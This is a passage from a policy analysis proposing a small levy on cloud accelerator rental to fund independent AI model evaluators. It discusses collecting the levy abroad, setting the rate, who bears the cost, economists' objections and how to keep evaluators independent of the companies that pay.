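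The United States should also avoid charging more for a foreign cloud than for a domestic one. A reverse charge of 0.2 percent on the Norwegian rental would match the levy in Virginia, so Norway would have little reason to object. A much higher charge on payments abroad would look like a tariff on Norwegian computing.

### Export licenses as leverage

The US government has some power over foreign providers because most of them want American chips. Where the November 2026 export rule requires a license, the Commerce Department could try to make the operator agree, as a condition of approval, to report its American customers' bills or collect the levy.

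This would work best in a country such as Malaysia, where shipments of advanced chips generally need a license and an operator with plans for 20,000 of them could hardly refuse. It would do little in Norway, where a provider with only European and American customers would have no reason to seek a license under the November rule. The leverage also shrinks once an operator has its chips, and operators that use Chinese chips need no American license.

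The law is another obstacle. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports to protect national security and foreign policy, and a court might find that collecting a tax serves neither purpose. The same law forbids the department from charging a fee for license applications. Holding up chips for an allied country over a few thousand dollars of levy would also be a poor use of a security tool.

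A more modest option, which might be more realistic, is for the government to process licenses faster for operators that voluntarily report their American customers. Congress would need to authorize the tax authority to use those reports, and the developer would remain liable for the levy if an operator declined to report.

### A levy shared by several countries

If the United States, Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union adopted the same rate, threshold and definition of an accelerator, each country would charge its own developers for their computing worldwide. These countries would also charge developers from outside the group for computing they rented or ran within it.

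Countries that charge the levy would need a rule against double charging. If a French developer rented $30 million of accelerators in Virginia and $20 million in France, the US levy would be $40,000 and the French levy on the worldwide total would be $80,000. France would subtract the $40,000 paid in the US, so the developer would pay $80,000 in total instead of $120,000.

The members would also have to apply a single exemption to each customer's total rentals across the group. Otherwise, a developer from outside the group could rent $10 million of accelerators in each of five member countries and owe nothing on $50 million. If the members added up their providers' reports, the developer would owe $80,000. Tax authorities would have to exchange information about individual customers, as they already do for income tax under treaties.

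Even a small group of countries would cover most leading developers outside China. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned, and Mistral as French. A worldwide charge would apply to computing these companies rent in India or Malaysia, even if neither country joined. The United States alone could charge most of them, so the other members would add few developers. They would mainly contribute their cloud providers' records, which the US authority could use to check what a developer rents abroad.

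The levy would need American participation, because without the United States it would lose its largest payers and the records of the largest cloud providers. Irwin and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI superpowers will veto token taxes. A levy based on the developer's home country would send most of the money to the US government, although people around the world use the models. Irwin and colleagues want the revenue from their token tax to go to the countries where people use AI. The members of a shared levy could achieve something similar by paying the money into a joint fund and giving the test results to every member's government.

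The largest gap would be China. Irwin and colleagues name DeepSeek and Alibaba as its leading developers. If Alibaba rented accelerators in Germany, it would pay the levy there, but neither company would pay it on computing in China. Both have published models that anyone can download, so evaluators could test those without the companies' cooperation, but the developers that do pay the levy would fund the tests.

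## Setting the rate and working out who pays

The levy's rate depends on how much money evaluators need each year and how much accelerator rental the government can apply it to. At 0.2 percent, the rate in most of the examples so far, $100 billion of rental would bring in $200 million. Public budgets show roughly whether $200 million is a sensible amount, but the $100 billion is much harder to check.

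### What public evaluators spend

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, had £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the government department that funds it, planned £60 million a year (about $80 million) from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to about £100 million a year ($134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

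Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund.

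The White House and Congress both seem willing to spend more on CAISI. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a plan to give CAISI $28 million in fiscal 2027. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A pending AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Such bills usually only authorize spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

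IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million for all the related work in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the industry. IFP sets computing at only 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, or a little under $6 million, which would rent about 240 H100s all year at $2.74 an hour each.

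These budgets cover whole institutions, so the cost of testing one model is partly a guess. Suppose ten technical staff spend three months on it. Using IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for the full cost of each person, that is $875,000, and IFP's allowances for overhead, contractors and computing raise it to about $1.1 million. Testing 30 models a year this thoroughly would cost $34 million, plus the cost of writing the tests.

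A $200 million fund could pay for IFP's $84 million version of CAISI and leave $116 million for independent evaluators and a reserve. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure reflects the relative size of the two governments' budgets more than the amount of testing needed, since both would test many of the same models.

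### How much rental there is to charge

Cloud companies' accounts don't separate accelerator rental from storage, software and ordinary web hosting. Amazon Web Services had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024 and Google Cloud about $43 billion. Microsoft reported more than $75 billion for Azure in the year to June 2025. If 15 percent of this $226 billion came from renting accelerators, the taxable base would be $34 billion. The 15 percent is a guess, and $34 billion is a low case because these companies have grown since.

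Estimating the base from construction spending gives a higher figure. Under the cost formula for owned clusters, the $700 billion that hyperscalers are expected to spend in 2026 would produce about $201 billion of computing a year. If they rented out three-quarters of it, the base would be about $150 billion. Some of the spending goes to ordinary servers and to buildings that won't open for a year or more, which makes the estimate too high for 2026. But the estimate also leaves out everything the companies built earlier.

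The $100 billion in the examples lies between these cases, but it is only an illustration. Congress could get a much better figure by making providers report their rentals for a year before the levy starts.

Any estimate also has to avoid counting rentals between providers twice, so it should follow the levy's rule and count only what the last customer in the chain pays. CoreWeave, a specialist chip-rental firm, had revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024, and 62 percent of it, about $1.2 billion, came from Microsoft. If Microsoft rented those chips to its own customers, Azure's revenue already includes their payments, and adding the $1.2 billion would count the same chips twice. If Microsoft used the chips for its own products, the $1.2 billion was the final rental and belongs in the base.

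The exemption reduces the base further. If 1,000 customer groups each had $10 million exempt, the base would fall from $100 billion to $90 billion. The rate would then have to be 0.22 percent to raise $200 million.

### From the budget to the rate

The calculation is the one the FCC uses for the Universal Service Fund, adjusted for levy that goes unpaid:

rate = required revenue ÷ (taxable rental × share collected)

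The last term is the fraction of the levy due that the authority receives. If the authority collects all of it, raising $200 million from a $100 billion base requires a rate of 0.2 percent. If half of the rental escapes the levy, the rate has to be 0.4 percent.

| Taxable rental | Share collected | Rate to raise $84 million | Rate to raise $200 million | Rate to raise $850 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
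| $34 billion | All | 0.25 percent | 0.59 percent | 2.5 percent |
| $34 billion | Half | 0.49 percent | 1.2 percent | 5 percent |
| $100 billion | All | 0.08 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.85 percent |
| $100 billion | Half | 0.17 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.7 percent |
| $150 billion | All | 0.06 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.57 percent |
| $150 billion | Half | 0.11 percent | 0.27 percent | 1.1 percent |

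Even in the low case, with half the rental escaping the levy, a rate of about 1.2 percent would raise $200 million. Lawmakers should settle the budget before the rate, because the table shows that an $850 million fund could need a rate as high as Wyden's "low single-digit" tax. Most of the arguments that depend on the levy being tiny would then no longer apply.

Raising the rate to make up for evasion makes honest customers pay what evaders owe. If the rate doubled, a group with $40 million of cloud rental would pay $120,000 instead of $60,000. Spending some of the levy on audits first would usually be fairer.

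The authority can correct its estimates each year. Suppose it sets a rate of 0.2 percent on $100 billion of rental, expecting $200 million, and receives $160 million, leaving the fund $40 million short. If it again collected about 80 percent of what it was due, raising $240 million the following year would require a rate of 0.3 percent if rental stayed at $100 billion. If rental grew to $150 billion, 0.2 percent would still be enough. A reserve of several months' spending would let the authority spread such corrections over a few years.

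Gordon and Patel point out that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If an evaluation fund has a fixed budget, the rate can rise to compensate. If rental fell by a third, from $100 billion to $67 billion, the rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

### Who bears the levy

How much of the levy the developer bears depends on how providers and customers react to a change in price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1 percent. In a competitive market, the standard result is:

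customer's share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If providers can easily build more data centers, supply is elastic and competition keeps the price close to cost. Providers then can't absorb much of the levy, because they would stop building if they earned less. With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, customers bear 80 percent of the levy. On a taxable rental of $1 billion, the levy is $2 million and customers bear $1.6 million of it.

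When chips are scarce, the provider bears the levy instead. Suppose there are 10,000 chips for rent this year, and customers will rent all of them at $4 an hour but not at a higher price. The levy doesn't change what the chips are worth to customers, so the price including the levy stays at $4 and the provider keeps about $3.99. Rental prices rose during much of 2026, which suggests that providers would have borne a good part of a levy introduced then. As new data centers open, more of the cost would shift to customers.

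Fixed-price contracts delay both outcomes. On a five-year reservation at $100 million a year, the levy comes to $900,000. The customer bears it if the provider has the right to add it to the bill. Otherwise, the provider may have to. When the contract ends, the two sides negotiate a new price, and the state of the market again affects who bears the levy.

A developer can pass its share of the levy on to users. If computing makes up half of its costs, a 0.2 percent levy raises its total costs by 0.1 percent, or two cents on a $20 monthly subscription. The developer might not bother to change its prices. Irwin and colleagues list pass-through among the open questions about token taxes and suggest simulating it. The effect of a levy this small would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in rental prices.

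### Objections to taxing computing power

Several economists oppose any compute tax. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose Brookings Institution paper is the most cited in this debate, wrote that such a tax "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution" (quoted in Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*). They are more sympathetic to taxing the AI services that consumers buy.

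The steel comparison rests on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under their assumptions, a government should tax final products but not the goods used to make them, so that it doesn't distort how businesses produce things. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies this to computing, which is used in drug research, weather forecasts and fraud detection. He adds that taxes on inputs compound along the supply chain, and claims that a 10 percent tariff on car parts can become a 30 percent tax on the finished car.

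An evaluation levy on cloud rental is a tax on a business input, so the objection applies in principle, but the effect would be small. Even if a 0.2 percent levy tripled as it passed through the supply chain, it would add only 0.6 percent to the price of the final product. The levy would also compound less than a tariff on parts, because it applies only to the last rental in a chain, not to model access.

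Albrecht himself supplies the main reason why the rate matters so much, which is that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate. A higher rate discourages more rentals, and the ones it discourages are worth more. If customers bear the whole levy, the loss is roughly:

loss = ½ × demand elasticity × rate² × taxable rental

The table uses a $100 billion base and a demand elasticity of 1, and ignores the small fall in revenue as rental declines.

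| Rate | Revenue | Economic loss | Loss per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $200 million | $200,000 | 0.1 cents |
| 3 percent | $3 billion | $45 million | 1.5 cents |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $500 million | 5 cents |

This calculation assumes that a rental benefits only the companies involved in it. Albrecht suggests that other companies may benefit by learning from someone else's training runs or building on the resulting models. In that case, the government should perhaps subsidize computing. In the example, a 0.2 percent levy discourages about $200 million of rental, so outsiders would lose $40 million if every dollar of rental brought them 20 cents of benefit.

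That is 20 cents for each dollar raised. The ratio is the same whatever the levy's rate, so the objection applies to a small levy too. But nobody knows whether the benefit is 20 cents. Albrecht is skeptical of such arguments because people can assert whatever external benefit or harm suits them, and a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks also harms outsiders. Paying for tests out of general taxation has a cost to the economy too, which US guidelines on cost-benefit analysis long assumed to be 25 cents for each extra dollar of federal tax.

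Albrecht also objects that a compute tax is a tax on capital, which discourages investment and eventually lowers wages. For the $10 billion cluster, the levy of $5.73 million a year is 0.06 percent of its cost. An investor who expected a return of 10 percent a year would get 9.94 percent. That difference might deter a few marginal projects, but it seems unlikely to affect wages.

*Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026) gives the calculation behind the Cato Institute's warning about taxes on revenue. A 3 percent tax would cost the Tax Foundation's model data center $6.6 million, a fifth of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara, where other taxes already take 80 percent of profit, it would take the rest.

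At 0.2 percent, the same data center would pay $440,000, or 1.3 percent of its profit. Michel's calculation also assumes that the operator can't pass any of the tax on. His warning still applies to businesses with very thin margins. A reseller that earns 1 percent on its sales would lose a fifth of its profit if it had to absorb a 0.2 percent levy. It could probably raise its price, though, if its competitors had to collect the levy too.

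Michel argues that the income tax will capture the gains from AI if the investments pay off. This is a good argument against a tax meant to share those gains. An evaluation levy pays for testing, which a developer's model needs whether or not the developer makes money.

Most of the Reason Foundation's criticism doesn't apply to this levy, which is too small to discourage much computing and pays for tests of models already in use. The foundation argues that computing is not a vice, so the government shouldn't tax it to discourage its use, as it does with cigarettes. It also thinks it is too early to redesign the tax system for a future with little human work. Korinek's remark, which Albrecht quotes, that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" doesn't count against the levy either, because evaluators need only a little.

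Defining the tax is a more serious problem. Albrecht expects any definition of compute to be either so narrow that companies relabel their work or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. The Tax Foundation finds such gaps in the data center proposals. Senator Warner's bill depends on whether AI makes up 20 percent of a facility's work but gives no method for determining this, and Wyden's white paper exempts "internet infrastructure" without defining it. Charging the levy on all large accelerator rentals avoids the worst of these problems, and a low rate gives companies little reason to relabel their work. But Albrecht is right that every exemption becomes a target for lobbyists, and a low rate wouldn't prevent that.

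Administrative cost is a stronger objection to a small levy than to a large tax. Irwin and colleagues argue that the bureaucracy for a token tax would cost far less than the wage taxes governments stand to lose. That argument doesn't work for a levy that raises $200 million. If the register, the audits and the providers' software cost $20 million a year, collection would take 10% of the revenue. If they cost $60 million, it would be hard to justify the levy over paying evaluators from the federal budget, which needs no new collection system.

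### Supporters' replies

Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) quotes Senator Wyden presenting his data center tax as a way of "safeguarding taxpayer dollars". The same reasoning supports an evaluation levy. If a few companies create the need for expensive tests, they should pay for them, as banks pay for bank supervision. This also answers the objection about business inputs. When developers don't pay for testing, the price of AI leaves out part of the cost of making it safe to use, and a levy would make the price include some of that cost.

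The match is only approximate, because the levy is based on spending on chips, not on how dangerous a model is. A company that spends $1 billion serving a harmless chatbot pays more than one that spends $100 million training a dangerous biology model.

In its reply to Wyden's staff, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) came close to proposing money for evaluation. It listed "AI safety and literacy programs" among the valuable uses of the revenue, along with help for displaced workers and for communities near data centers. Under a general excise, evaluators would have to compete with those causes for money every year.

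To address concerns about innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest exempting small companies, as the levy's threshold already does, and introducing the tax gradually. They also suggest delaying a token tax until AI companies make large profits, but waiting would make less sense for this levy because it would delay the tests.

IFP prefers ordinary appropriations and internal transfers, and $84 million is a tiny amount for the federal government. The best argument for a levy over an appropriation is that it can provide steady money. It can do so only if the law appropriates the proceeds to the fund in advance. If the proceeds went into the general budget, Congress could collect $200 million from developers and still give evaluators $15 million.

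### Keeping the payers away from the tests

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be among the largest providers collecting the levy, and they also build models and invest in other developers. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's reorganization in October 2025, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

Irwin and colleagues describe cloud providers as independent verifiers of what AI companies report. They note that a provider and a developer may be the same company, and would apply the same duties to it. But that company would be checking its own reports, so the verification wouldn't be independent.

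The conflict of interest is fairly harmless when providers only collect the levy. Suppose a provider owns 27 percent of a developer and hides $100 million of its rental. The developer saves $200,000 in levy, and the provider's share of that is $54,000, too little for a large company to risk a tax fraud case. But if a bad test result delayed the developer's next model and cost it $500 million, the provider's share of the loss would be $135 million, 2,500 times as much. Providers can therefore handle the money, subject to audits, but they should have no influence over the tests.

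Payers can gain influence over a regulator without anyone intending it. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees to review their products. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. If an evaluation levy had to be renewed in the same way, developers and cloud providers could ask for shorter tests in return for supporting it.

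Donations create a similar dependence. HM Treasury says Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits don't directly compromise the lab's work, because it will look for biological threats, but an evaluator funded this way would depend on the companies it tests. IFP supports a foundation through which industry could help fund CAISI's partnerships and fellowships. A compulsory levy is safer because a company can't reduce its payment when it dislikes a result.

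Public money doesn't guarantee independence from the government, either. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff report to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an unnamed official who blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Giving this center $200 million from an evaluation levy would let it hire far more staff, but wouldn't by itself make it freer to publish.

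A better arrangement would divide the work among four bodies.

| Body | What it does | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Collects the levy and pays the tax authority | Choosing evaluators or seeing results early |
| Tax authority | Audits returns and pays the total into the fund | Telling the fund what each company paid |
| Evaluation fund | Chooses evaluators, assigns models to them and pays them | Taking gifts from developers or providers, or changing results |
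| Evaluator | Tests the models and publishes the results | Taking money or free computing from companies it tests |

Suppose a developer pays a $2 million levy, and the fund pays an evaluator $1.1 million to test the developer's new model. The fee doesn't depend on the result. If the developer halves its computing the next year, its levy falls by about half, but the evaluator's fee stays the same. The fund also sets its budget before the authority sets the rate, so evaluators as a group don't earn more when developers buy more chips.

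The fund's board members would need fixed terms and a ban on owning shares in AI developers or cloud providers. Evaluators would need contracts of several years, so that the board couldn't drop one after an awkward report. Evaluators would also have to rent accelerators from the providers that collect the levy, and should pay the market price out of their grants.

Fixed terms may not stop a president from pressuring the board. The law should therefore give evaluators the right to publish without the board's approval. The government could withhold details that would help an attacker, such as working instructions for a weapon, but it would have to publish the overall result and disclose that it had withheld details.
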